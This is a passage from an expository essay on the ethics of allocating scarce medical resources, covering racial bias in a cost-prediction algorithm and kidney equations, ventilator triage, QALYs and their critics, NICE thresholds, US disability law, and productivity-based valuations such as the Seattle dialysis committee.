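Death in the hospital is a reasonable measure of what the ventilator plans are meant to prevent. A commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses had a much worse target. It predicted health care costs, although its designers wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs.

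Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick White patients. Suppose two people have the same four chronic diseases, but one sees doctors regularly and has bills of $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and has bills of $8,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the first person as needier. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity in illness at the same score would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

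The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth, the manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Changing what the model predicts produced this large gain, and the change was possible because the health systems already held a better record of need. The new target probably still has the old problem, since people who rarely see a doctor also receive fewer diagnoses. A further check would have to use a measure that depends less on past visits, such as blood tests given to everyone.

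### Race in the kidney equations

Doctors use creatinine to calculate the eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), which approximates how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. US patients not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to about 20. Older equations raised the estimate for Black patients to allow for their higher average creatinine. A widely used version from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159, so a Black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 got 20.9 and did not qualify.

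The difference in average creatinine thus worked against Black patients in both systems, although SOFA ignored race and the kidney equations included it. They lost priority for ventilators because SOFA made them appear sicker than they were, and for kidneys because the race term made them appear healthier. Whether a formula mentions race is therefore a poor test of its fairness, which also depends on which way its errors move patients in the ranking.

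Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that patients reached the threshold sooner when their kidney function was estimated without the race term. They also found that common estimates agreed poorly with direct measurements of kidney function, so removing the term does not make the estimate accurate for each patient.

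In June 2022 the US transplant network required race-neutral equations for new registrations. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that the change did not apply to Black patients already on the list. Kidney allocation gives weight to waiting time, so the old equation still affected patients' ranking through the dates they had started waiting. In January 2023 the network ordered hospitals to search old medical records for Black patients who could have qualified sooner and to credit them with the lost time.

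By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit. The median credit was 1.7 years, which is substantial given an average wait of three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a study published in March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi of Boston Children's Hospital and colleagues compared the trend in transplant rates before and after the policy began among 181,314 candidates (HealthDay, 2026). Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. It then declined slowly, but at the same pace as among other candidates, so the decline does not suggest that the policy was wearing off.

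Waiting-time credit should increase access to kidneys from deceased donors but have little effect on living-donor transplants. HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in living-donor transplants, which makes it more likely that the credit caused the increase. If the supply of kidneys were fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for the 31% of candidates who were Black would mean a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the others. The study found no significant loss for them, but growth in the total number of transplants could have hidden one.

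The repair also depends on old laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients at one transplant center who were eligible for a review. Only 109 received credit, while 104 lacked the required records and nine had died. People who had seen doctors least often before their kidneys failed were likely to have the fewest old blood tests, so unequal past care could also limit who received credit. Patients who had never reached the waiting list received none. For those on the list, a better place does not determine whether a hospital accepts an organ on their behalf, and race may also affect that decision.

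### Recalibration and reserved shares

The most direct remedy in ventilator triage is recalibration, which means adjusting predictions or cutoffs until they match outcomes within each group. Miller and colleagues' two-point shift is a simple version, but it would put race into the triage rule when kidney medicine has taken race out of its equations. It would also apply a group average to individuals it may not fit.

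The adjustment might also be wrong in another hospital. Miller and colleagues could not identify the cause of the racial difference, so it is hard to tell where the adjustment applies. They argue that in triage, ensuring equity matters more than understanding causes. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) found no significant racial difference in age-adjusted survival among ventilated patients in Rochester, New York. White patients there had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black patients, so giving Black patients two extra points of allowance could have overcorrected. A hospital would need to test the adjustment on its own recent patients, but small groups may have too few deaths for a reliable test.

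Even a perfectly calibrated score would not give groups equal access to care. If an epidemic hits one community harder, more of its members will need a ventilator, and ranking individuals by their chance of survival does not account for that greater need. Miller and colleagues point to reserve systems as one answer. A hospital with ten ventilators might set aside three for patients from disadvantaged neighborhoods and rank those patients only against one another for these three.

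Reserving part of the supply for a category of patients also avoids the effects of some calibration errors. If a score adds two points to everyone in the category, their order within it stays the same. Reserves help less when the category is a neighborhood and the error varies by race, because the score can still misrank patients within the neighborhood. Someone also has to decide how much to reserve, and that can't be determined from survival data.

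A milder option is to use social disadvantage as a tiebreaker, as US national guidance did for vaccines. Ties are so common in New York's plan that the tiebreaker could decide most of the choices.

### Lives, life-years and racial disparity

Herington and colleagues also simulated several ventilator rules, using 3,707 hospital admissions from 2020 and 2021. With enough ventilators for half the patients, the simulation drew them in pairs and gave the one ventilator to whoever ranked higher. Patients who got it had the outcome they had in reality, and the researchers assumed that the others died. They repeated this 1,000 times. The figures below are gains over a lottery, per 1,000 patients in each group:

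| Rule | Lives, all patients | Lives, Black | Lives, Hispanic | Lives, White | Life-years, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 28.7 | 99.9 | 143.4 | 4.3 | 3,408 |
| Lowest SOFA score first | 16.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 12.5 | 839 |
| New York's three SOFA tiers | 13.2 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 416 |

The age rule saved the most lives and the most life-years, so the researchers conclude that the two goals did not conflict. They did conflict, however, in the choice between Colorado's rule and the raw SOFA score. Colorado's rule saved fewer lives (14.7 compared with 16.7) but more life-years (999 compared with 839).

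Apart from the lottery, New York's rule gave the most racially equal results but saved the fewest lives. Herington and colleagues call choosing it "levelling down", meaning that equality holds some groups back while hardly helping anyone else. The term fits well when the rule is compared with the raw SOFA score. In a population of the study's size and makeup, switching from New York's tiers to the raw score would save about 20 more Black and Hispanic patients and about 3 fewer White patients. The argument is weaker for the age rule, which would save about 68 more Black and Hispanic patients but about 26 fewer White patients. The age rule may still be the better policy, but its defenders have to justify that loss to the people who bear it.

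The age rule gave Black and Hispanic patients in Rochester more of the ventilators because they were on average 8 to 11 years younger than White patients. It did not correct SOFA's racial errors, and in a city where the Black patients were older, it could shift ventilators away from them.

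## Health gain: life-years, quality adjustment and what they leave out

Counts of lives and life-years don't measure how healthy people are during the time they gain. A year spent mostly in bed counts as much as a year of full activity. Health economists therefore multiply each year by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is death, to get quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). Ten years at a weight of 0.7 come to 7 QALYs, as do seven years in full health. If a treatment turns four years at 0.5 into ten years at 0.8, the gain is 8 − 2 = 6 QALYs.

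The disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), the usual unit in global estimates of disease burden, measures losses instead. Its weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for death:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × disability weight)

Someone who lives ten years with a condition weighted 0.2, then dies 15 years short of a reference life expectancy, loses 2 + 15 = 17 DALYs. Early versions of the DALY also gave extra weight to years in young adulthood. Disputes about who should get a treatment mostly concern QALYs.

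### Where the weights come from

In a time trade-off interview, a person imagines living ten years in a given state of poor health and says how many years of full health would be equally good. If the answer is seven, the weight is 7/10, or 0.7. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between staying in that state and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills. The interviewer varies *p* until the person has no preference, and that value of *p* is the weight. Most people dislike gambling with their lives, so the standard gamble tends to produce higher weights for the same state.

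Interviewers cannot ask about every illness, so they use general descriptions of health. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth paying for, prefers a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression (NICE, 2026). The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels for each, which makes 3,125 possible health states.

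*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) derives the new British weights from time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults. Each person valued ten health states. The interviews covered 102 states in all, and values for the rest came from a statistical model.

Some health states have weights below zero. To value such a state, the interviewer describes ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state. Someone who considers four healthy years equally good gives the state a weight of (4 − 10)/10, or −0.6. The worst state in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* has a weight of −0.567, so keeping a patient alive in that state for a year counts as a loss.

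### Three counts, three patients

In this invented example, three patients will each die within weeks without a liver transplant, and only one liver is available. George's health weight is low because he also has a spinal injury, which is unrelated to his liver disease.

| | Age | Chance of surviving the operation | Years of life afterward | Health weight | Expected lives saved | Expected life-years | Expected QALYs |
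|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 70 | 95% | 10 | 0.8 | **0.95** | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| George | 35 | 80% | 30 | 0.5 | 0.80 | **24** | 12 |
| Hana | 50 | 85% | 20 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 17 | **15.3** |

Farah ranks first if we count lives, George if we count life-years and Hana if we count QALYs. NICE normally discounts future health by 3.5% a year, which would lower every patient's life-years and QALYs but wouldn't change who ranks first on each measure.

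The case for choosing Hana rests on four premises:

1. Health gain can be measured on a single scale, such as QALYs.
2. Gains to different people can be added together.
3. Each unit of gain counts equally, whoever receives it.
4. The best allocation is the one with the largest total gain.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion is close to official policy in Britain. *Changes to NICE regulations*, a consultation by the UK health department, describes NICE's role as ensuring that limited resources "deliver maximum health benefit for patients". Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to accept that some patients will lose more health than others gain.

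### Adaptation and the choice of judges

The public usually rates a disability as worse than the people who live with it do. In a study by Sackett and Torrance (1978), the public gave life on dialysis a weight of 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it 0.56. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) paged 49 dialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people at random moments for a week and found no significant difference in mood, although the healthy people had expected dialysis to make them much less happy. *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021), by the disability rights group DREDF, objects on the same grounds to weights below zero, which rate a state as worse than death, because people in those states often disagree.

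NICE still uses the public's values. Its defenders argue that taxpayers fund the service and anyone may need it. They also argue that some patients adapt by giving up things they used to care about, which is still a loss. That explains some of the gap between patients' ratings and the public's, but people can also adapt by learning skills or finding new interests, and it would be odd to overrule their ratings in those cases.

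Switching to patients' weights would help patients in some cases and disadvantage them in others, because a higher weight for a condition makes it more valuable to save people who have it but less valuable to cure them. Keeping a dialysis patient alive for a year is worth 0.39 QALYs by the public's weight and 0.56 by the patients'. If a kidney transplant raises a patient's weight to 0.85, the improvement in quality is worth 0.46 QALYs a year by the public's weight but only 0.29 by the patients'.

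The new British weights have had this effect, though they still come from the public. When analysts recalculated 39 past decisions, total QALYs rose in every appraisal. According to NICE, the cost per QALY gained fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs but rose by a median of 59% for non-cancer drugs that improve quality of life without extending life, such as treatments for migraine and psoriasis. NICE acknowledged that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), published by the drug industry's trade association, reports that NICE confirmed the change on 27 August 2026. The association's own analysis of 71 appraisals found the same pattern.

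The weights can be measured consistently, but a single number has to serve two conflicting purposes. The scale is good enough to show that curing blindness is a larger gain than curing hay fever. It is much less reliable for close comparisons such as Hana's 15.3 and George's 12. If George's weight were 0.65 instead of 0.5, his gain would be larger than Hana's.

### Whether gains add up across people

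John Taurek argues in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that the number of people who can be saved should not determine whom we save. In his example, there is a single dose of a drug. David needs all of it to survive, while five strangers need a fifth each. Taurek argues that if David owned the drug, he would be permitted to use it and let the five die. If five deaths were simply a worse outcome than one, it is hard to see why David would be allowed to bring them about. Each of the six stands to lose one life, and nobody suffers the combined loss of the five. Taurek would therefore toss a coin to decide between David and the five, which gives each person an equal chance of survival.

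Transplant surgeons can face a similar choice because some livers can be split. One liver might save either a patient who needs all of it or two patients who could each use part. Choosing the pair saves two patients, while a coin toss saves 1.5 on average. A weighted lottery, in which each patient contributes one ticket to their side, gives the pair a two-thirds chance and saves about 1.67 on average.

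Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that David may be allowed to favor his own life, as most people think anyone may, but that it doesn't follow that a stranger can ignore the numbers. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers an argument that avoids adding up losses. When one patient's claim competes with another's, the two balance. If a second patient joins one side, deciding by coin toss treats the case as if that patient weren't there, so the added patient can reasonably object. Critics answer that the added patient's claim tips the balance only in combination with another person's, so the argument still adds claims together.

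The case for saving two people over one seems stronger than the case for flipping a coin to decide. But it shows only that equally serious claims add up, not that enough small benefits can outweigh a life. Oregon's first ranked list went wrong by letting them do so.

In 1990 Oregon ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness, to decide what Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, would cover. The health weights came partly from a telephone survey of about 1,000 residents. David Hadorn's *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991) reports how some of the results came about:

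| | Health gain per year | Years of benefit | Cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | 371 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | 377 |

Capping a tooth and removing an appendix each cost roughly $120 per QALY. For the price of one appendectomy, Oregon could cap about 150 teeth, with slightly more total benefit. After an outcry, the state withdrew its list of treatment priorities and drew up a new one that ranked categories of treatment first and placed life-saving care high.

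Hadorn's explanation was the "rule of rescue", a phrase the ethicist Albert Jonsen coined in 1986 for the sense of duty to save identifiable people from imminent death. David Eddy, a physician and health economist, put much of the blame on poor data and pointed out that people were comparing one tooth with one appendix instead of 150 teeth with one appendix. Both explanations are plausible. Better data would have changed the ranking of many items, but the method would still have allowed enough treated teeth to outweigh a life.

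### Disability as double jeopardy

John Harris attacked the third premise in *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987). Counting every QALY equally does not count every person equally, because people who can gain fewer QALYs get less. Harris calls the result double jeopardy. If the hospital chooses Hana because George's spinal injury gives him a lower health weight, the injury that has already harmed George also leads to his death.

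Peter Singer, John McKie and colleagues (1995) answered by asking what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be disabled. They argued that self-interested people would want the rule that gave them the greatest expected amount of healthy life, and so would accept a lower chance of rescue if their quality of life turned out to be worse. Harris replied that a person who wants to go on living loses everything by dying, whatever their health.

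The weights cannot settle this dispute, because a time trade-off compares two possible futures for one person. George might be willing to give up half of those 30 years to walk again without agreeing that saving him is half as important as saving someone who can walk. Drawing that conclusion from his preference requires a moral premise, and the interviews provide no evidence for it.

Harris's objection is strongest when a disability does not affect whether the treatment works, and weaker when a condition reduces the chance of surviving the operation, because ignoring that condition wastes organs. Harris also objects to ranking people by the number of years they can expect to gain. This would make it wrong to prefer a patient with 30 years to gain over one with six months, a conclusion few people accept.

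### Fair innings and priority to the worst off

Farah is 70 and George is 35. According to the fair innings argument, everyone is entitled to try for a normal span of life, and years beyond it are a bonus. A strict version with a limit of 70 ranks George ahead of Farah, however much Farah stands to gain. It also treats patients of 69 and 71 very differently.

Alan Williams, one of the economists who developed the QALY, proposed in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997) that health gains should count for more the fewer QALYs a person can expect over their whole life. This weighting takes account of past illness as well as age. Applied consistently, it would also favor men over women, because women live longer on average.

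A more general view, which Parfit named the priority view, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. How much more depends on the formula used. Suppose that George has had 30 QALYs so far and Hana 46. If the value of a life rises with the square root of its total QALYs, saving Hana adds 1.04 on average and saving George 0.98. If it rises with the logarithm, which gives even more priority to the worse off, saving George adds 0.32 on average and saving Hana 0.28.

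Defenders of maximizing total health gain reply that, under a strong priority for the sickest patients, a health service could spend its whole budget on tiny improvements for them. This is a good reason to limit the priority, but not to eliminate it.

### What people say they value

Many people will give up some health gain for a fairer distribution. Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked about two screening tests for colon cancer. One was cheap enough for everyone and would save 1,000 lives, while the other would save 1,100 lives but could reach only half the population. Among 568 prospective jurors, 56% favored the less effective test, as did 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision making.

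The health economist Erik Nord argued that researchers should ask about such choices directly. In a person trade-off, respondents say how many people would have to be cured of a condition to equal the value of saving one life. If the answer is *N*, the condition's weight is 1 − 1/*N*, so an answer of 100 gives a weight of 0.99. Drawing on such studies, Nord, Pinto and colleagues (1999) suggested weights of around 0.99 for moderate trouble getting around and 0.8 for needing help to move around at all, far higher than typical time trade-off weights. With these weights, saving a disabled person's life has nearly full value, and tooth capping ranks well below appendectomy.

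Surveys also show concern for severity. Linley and Hughes (2013) asked 4,118 adults in Great Britain to divide a fixed budget between two groups of patients. Respondents favored patients with severe diseases but gave no special priority to those who had cancer or a rare disease or were at the end of life.

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 US households on life-saving programs. The median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old as valuable as saving seven 60-year-olds. A 20-year-old has roughly three times as many years left, so this answer favors the young by much more than counting life-years would, and is closer to fair innings. But answers depend on the question, and Nord, Richardson and colleagues (1995) found very limited support among Australians for maximizing health when it meant that the elderly would lose access to care.

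People also seem to care about the size of the gain. Nord and colleagues reported in 1996 that Australians took into account how long a benefit would last. Rowen, Brazier and colleagues (2016) asked 3,669 people in the UK to choose between groups of patients. Respondents tended to choose the group with the larger QALY gain, and support for those with the greatest burden of illness was less consistent. The evidence fits the view that people want larger gains but also want to limit how much the worst off lose to achieve them.

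### Two repairs

NICE's severity modifier gives extra weight to QALYs gained from treatments for the most serious conditions. NICE measures severity by estimating how many future QALYs patients lose compared with similar people who don't have the disease. It multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or 85% of their expected total, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%.

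Farah, George and Hana would each lose nearly everything, so all three get the 1.7 multiplier and their order stays the same. The modifier matters only when someone less ill joins the list. Suppose Ivan can expect 20 years at 0.65 without a transplant and, after allowing for the risks of surgery, 32 years at 0.9 with one. Without liver disease, Ivan could expect 30 QALYs. Ivan's loss is therefore 17 QALYs, which gives a multiplier of 1.2.

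The other repair, the equal value of life-years gained, comes from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US nonprofit that assesses drug prices. The measure gives every added year of life the same weight, about 0.85, regardless of the patient's health. Improvements in health during years the patient would have lived anyway count as usual.

| | QALYs gained | With severity modifier | Equal value of life-years gained |
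|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| George | 12.0 | 20.4 | **20.4** |
| Hana | 15.3 | **26.0** | 14.5 |
| Ivan | **15.8** | 19.0 | 15.2 |

The severity modifier moves Hana ahead of Ivan but does not address double jeopardy. Equal value ranks George first, but it ignores health during the added years, so a drug that gives people ten more years in good health would score the same as one that gives them ten more years in severe pain.

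### Disability law in the United States

The US has restricted these measures since 1992, when the federal government rejected Oregon's revised plan as a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act because it still drew on the public's ratings of life with a disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage or payment. AAFA (2023), an asthma and allergy charity, quotes the clause, which also covers any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability".

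Former members of Congress argue in Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities* (2026) for extending the QALY ban to other programs, including Medicaid. The House passed a bill to do so in 2024, but it did not become law. Its successor, the Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025, went to two committees on the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket (2025) lists no further action. The Alliance for Aging Research (2023) warned that banning the QALY by name could leave room for other methods with the same effect.

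A broader rule took effect in 2024 under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination in federally funded programs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) bars recipients of federal health funds from denying people care, or giving them unequal access to it, by using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". A hospital that ranked Hana above George because of George's health weight would very probably break this rule. The wording does not obviously forbid ranking patients by unadjusted life-years, because that does not discount anyone's years. The wording also does not mention gains in quality of life.

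On 23 September 2026, a federal court in Texas struck down the 2024 regulation's requirement to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting, after the government stopped defending it. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) does not list the provision on value measures, which remains in force. That provision may still be at risk. According to Texas, Alaska, Florida and HHS's *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), the states had asked the court to strike down the whole regulation, and the settlement dismissed their remaining claims without prejudice, so they can sue again.

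The same regulation affects triage scores and transplant lists. HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) notes that SOFA's brain component gives worse scores to people who cannot speak or move on command. A patient with cerebral palsy may have been unable to do so since birth and be at no greater risk of dying, so hospitals may have to adjust the score. HHS also describes a 2019 case in which a medical center refused to evaluate an autistic patient for a heart transplant, partly because it expected problems with care after surgery. The center agreed to reconsider and to take into account the support available to the patient.

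More controversially, HHS considers that giving disabled patients lower priority because they may need more of a resource can be discrimination. This protects equal access, but fewer patients may survive as a result. If one patient needs a ventilator for 20 days and two others need it for ten days each, ignoring duration could mean saving one person instead of two.

### Budgets for unnamed patients, choices between named ones

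NICE decides whether the NHS should pay for a treatment for everyone with a given condition, using average costs and gains, rather than choosing between individuals such as George and Hana. In April 2026 its standard limit rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, the first formal increase since NICE began work in 1999. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* links the rise to a trade agreement. NICE defends the government's power to set the limit, arguing that elected politicians should decide overall spending in a tax-funded service. It expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses a year, on top of the current total of about 70. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

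The patients who lose out from such decisions are hard to identify. Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) estimated that the NHS produced an extra QALY for about £13,000 of ordinary spending. If that is roughly right and the budget is fixed, paying £30,000 for one QALY from a new drug means other patients lose about 2.3 QALYs, through longer waits or fewer staff. A higher limit is hard to reconcile with maximising health unless the government adds enough money to cover it.

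Maximizing health gain is easier to defend at this level. People do not yet know which diseases they will have, so a rule that increases total health improves most people's prospects, as Singer and colleagues argued. Once NICE approves a drug for a condition, a patient who also uses a wheelchair is normally as entitled to it as anyone else with that condition. Double jeopardy remains a problem for treatments whose typical patients are disabled, but the budget decision does not compare a disabled patient with a healthier one.

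Ranking individuals requires that comparison every time. Each difference in health weight can determine who lives, and the person who loses is identifiable. This may help explain why health services that use QALYs to decide which drugs to buy don't use them to rank patients for organs, and why the US transplant network rejected even a proposal to rank kidney patients by life-years gained.

Organ scores fall between the two cases. A committee writes the formula for patients it has never met, and Singer and colleagues' argument applies at that stage. The software then applies the formula to people already on the list. When the committee was meeting, many of them knew whether they were old or disabled, and so which rule would favor them.

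## Productivity and social worth as measures of a life

QALYs count only what a treatment does for the patient. A patient who survives may also raise children, pay taxes or treat other people, and some measures of a life try to include these contributions. *Productivity* is the output an economy loses when a person dies. *Social worth* is a judgment of someone's merit or contribution to society. *Instrumental value* comes from a person's specific role in saving others now. People often confuse the three, but a person can have one without another. In an epidemic, a tax lawyer may have high productivity and no instrumental value, while a badly paid hospital cleaner may have high instrumental value.

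### Pricing lost output

The human-capital method adds up what a person would have earned between now and retirement. It assumes nobody replaces a worker who dies, and it usually stops counting at about 65, as in *Cost-benefit analysis of vaccination*. The friction-cost method assumes the employer eventually hires someone who was out of work, so it counts lost output only until then.

*Cancer Premature Mortality Costs in Europe in 2020* (Hanly, Ortega-Ortega and Soerjomataram, 2022) applied both methods to the same 336,964 deaths of people aged 15 to 64. The estimated loss was €54.0 billion by the human-capital method, or about €160,000 per death, and €1.57 billion by the friction-cost method, or about €4,700 per death. The cancer with the highest cost per death was Hodgkin lymphoma, which tends to kill people younger, by the first method and esophageal cancer by the second. Filling a vacancy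 took an estimated 247 days in Czechia and 47 in Ireland, so by the friction-cost method, the death of a worker on the same wage costs about five times as much in Czechia as in Ireland.

Joan, Kira and Lucia are three invented American women. Joan is 40 and earns the median wage. Kira, also 40, looks after a disabled brother without pay. Lucia is 70 and retired. The figures below use the US wages and values of unpaid work in *Economic Value of Lost Productivity Attributable to Human Papillomavirus Cancer Mortality*. They assume Joan would work until 65, all three would live to 85, and Joan's employer would need 74 days to replace her, the European average in Hanly and colleagues' study.

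| | Paid work, human-capital method | Paid work, friction-cost method | Unpaid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan, employed, 40 | $1,113,000 | $9,100 | $1,027,000 |
| Kira, unpaid carer, 40 | $0 | $0 | $1,027,000 |
| Lucia, retired, 70 | $0 | $0 | $250,000 |

Discounting future earnings at 3.5% a year would cut Joan's first figure by about a third. Lucia's figure is zero because she has no earnings left to lose. A study that used averages for all women of 70, a few of whom still work, would put her figure at about $57,000.

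The last column shows how much the figures depend on what researchers count. It uses the average for all women of each age, so it probably overstates Joan's unpaid work and understates Kira's. According to *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, Grosse, Krueger and Pike (2018) included housework and volunteering in *Estimated annual and lifetime labor productivity in the United States, 2016*, at the estimated cost of hiring someone to do it. Many studies leave such work out, and *The economic burden of prostate cancer* acknowledges the common complaint that this discriminates against older people, who may still run a household or look after grandchildren.

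The time horizon matters here, as it did for the UK liver score. *Determining the indirect costs of suicide in Sweden* estimates the output lost in the first year at about €55,000 for a person aged 45 to 54 and €18,000 for one aged 18 to 24. Over a lifetime, the loss is greater for the younger person, at €1.6 million compared with €720,000.

### The value of a statistical life

Another approach is based on what people would pay to lower their own risk of death, rather than on their output. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a safety measure that cuts each person's risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. The measure would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay $10 million. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

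The value of a statistical life measures how much money people will trade for small changes in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 million, but none of them has agreed to die for that amount. A government can use the figure to decide whether a road barrier is worth building, because nobody knows in advance whom the barrier will save.

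The value of a statistical life can't reliably rank Joan, Kira and Lucia. If a hospital used the same average for everyone, all three would tie at $10 million. If it used each woman's own willingness to pay, the richest would tend to come first, because she gives up least by paying. Converting the figure into a value per year of life doesn't remove the problem, since that value also varies with age, peaking at about two-thirds of life expectancy according to *Obstructed Labor and Caesarean Delivery*. The figure is also based on choices about tiny risks, which provide very little evidence about how to value treatment for a patient who will almost certainly die within weeks without a liver.

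### The Seattle kidney committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a tube that stayed in the patient's arm and made repeated dialysis possible. Until then, permanent kidney failure was fatal. The center that opened in Seattle two years later could treat only about ten patients, at $15,000 a year each, so the county medical society appointed seven anonymous volunteers to choose the patients: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962) described their work in *Life* magazine.

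Doctors first removed medically unsuitable patients and advised the committee to reject children and anyone over 45. The committee then limited the pool to residents of Washington state, whose taxes had supported the research. It weighed the remaining candidates' age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential.

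Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates, none of whom could survive until another center opened. A housewife from Walla Walla could not afford to move her family to Seattle. A chemist and an accountant had the best education, but members thought their families were better provided for. The committee chose an aircraft worker with six children and a businessman with three, whose church work the surgeon took as a sign of character.

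The members were using two conflicting measures. Future contribution favored the chemist and the accountant, while the burden a death would leave on society favored men with many children and few savings. Alexander remarked that a sensible candidate would father a large family, get rid of his money and fall ill when there was little competition. Some members also had doubts. The surgeon had nearly voted for a lottery, and the state official said they were deciding on "a virtually intuitive basis".

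The best-known attack on the committee came in the late 1960s from the psychiatrist David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier. Sanford, in *What Scribner Wrought*, quotes their charge that the committee measured people by a "middle-class suburban value system". "The Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys," they wrote. They accepted that wide discretion might have been justified while dialysis was experimental. Once it no longer was, they preferred any of the alternatives they had considered to case-by-case comparisons of worth, though they didn't know which alternative was best. The Los Angeles Times (1991) later reported that wives and people of color had also fared badly.

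The committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when there was enough money to treat everyone doctors referred, and in 1972 Congress extended Medicare to most people with kidney failure. By 2007 the program cost $23.9 billion a year, according to Sanford. Spending ended this shortage, but it cannot end the shortage of livers in the same way.

### Age weights in the DALY

A milder version of the same idea entered global health statistics in the 1990s. The original DALY multiplied each year of life by a weight that depended on age:

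weight = 0.1658 × age × e^(−0.04 × age)

The age weight starts at zero, reaches 1.5 at age 25, and falls to 1.3 at 40 and 0.7 at 70. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, defended this pattern as reflecting how much the young and the old depend on adults. He was wary of justifying the weights by productivity alone, since the same logic would justify weighting by income, education or even ethnicity.

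Defenders could add that a weight based only on age treats people alike over a whole life, because anyone who lives long enough passes through every stage. That is a fair answer to the charge of favoritism, but someone who dies at six never reaches the ages that count most. The weights also go further than the fair innings argument supports. They make a year of illness at age three count less than a third as much as the same year at 25, and having lived only a few years is no reason to count a child's illness less.

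Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson's *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997) called the implications of age-weighting unacceptable. *Burden of disease in Thailand* left out the weights on the grounds that children and older people should not count for less than adults. The Global Burden of Disease study, for which Murray had designed the measure, dropped them in its 2010 edition.

### When benefits to others count

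The best case for considering productivity rests on the premise that benefits to third parties matter, not that productive people matter more. If Joan and Lucia would gain equally from a liver, but Joan's work and taxes would help more people afterward, a hospital that ignores this difference ignores the benefit to those people, some of whom may be patients too.

Wages are a poor measure of how much a person helps others. By that measure, Kira's help counts for nothing, although her brother may depend on her completely. Wages also vary for reasons that have little to do with usefulness. In the British figures used in *Lost productivity due to premature mortality in developed and emerging countries*, men's annual wages were £33,268 and women's £19,491. A man of 40 at the US median would score $1.42 million by the human-capital method, 28% more than Joan. Most of Joan's $1.1 million would never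 reach other people anyway, because she spends much of her pay on herself and someone else would probably soon be doing her job if she died.

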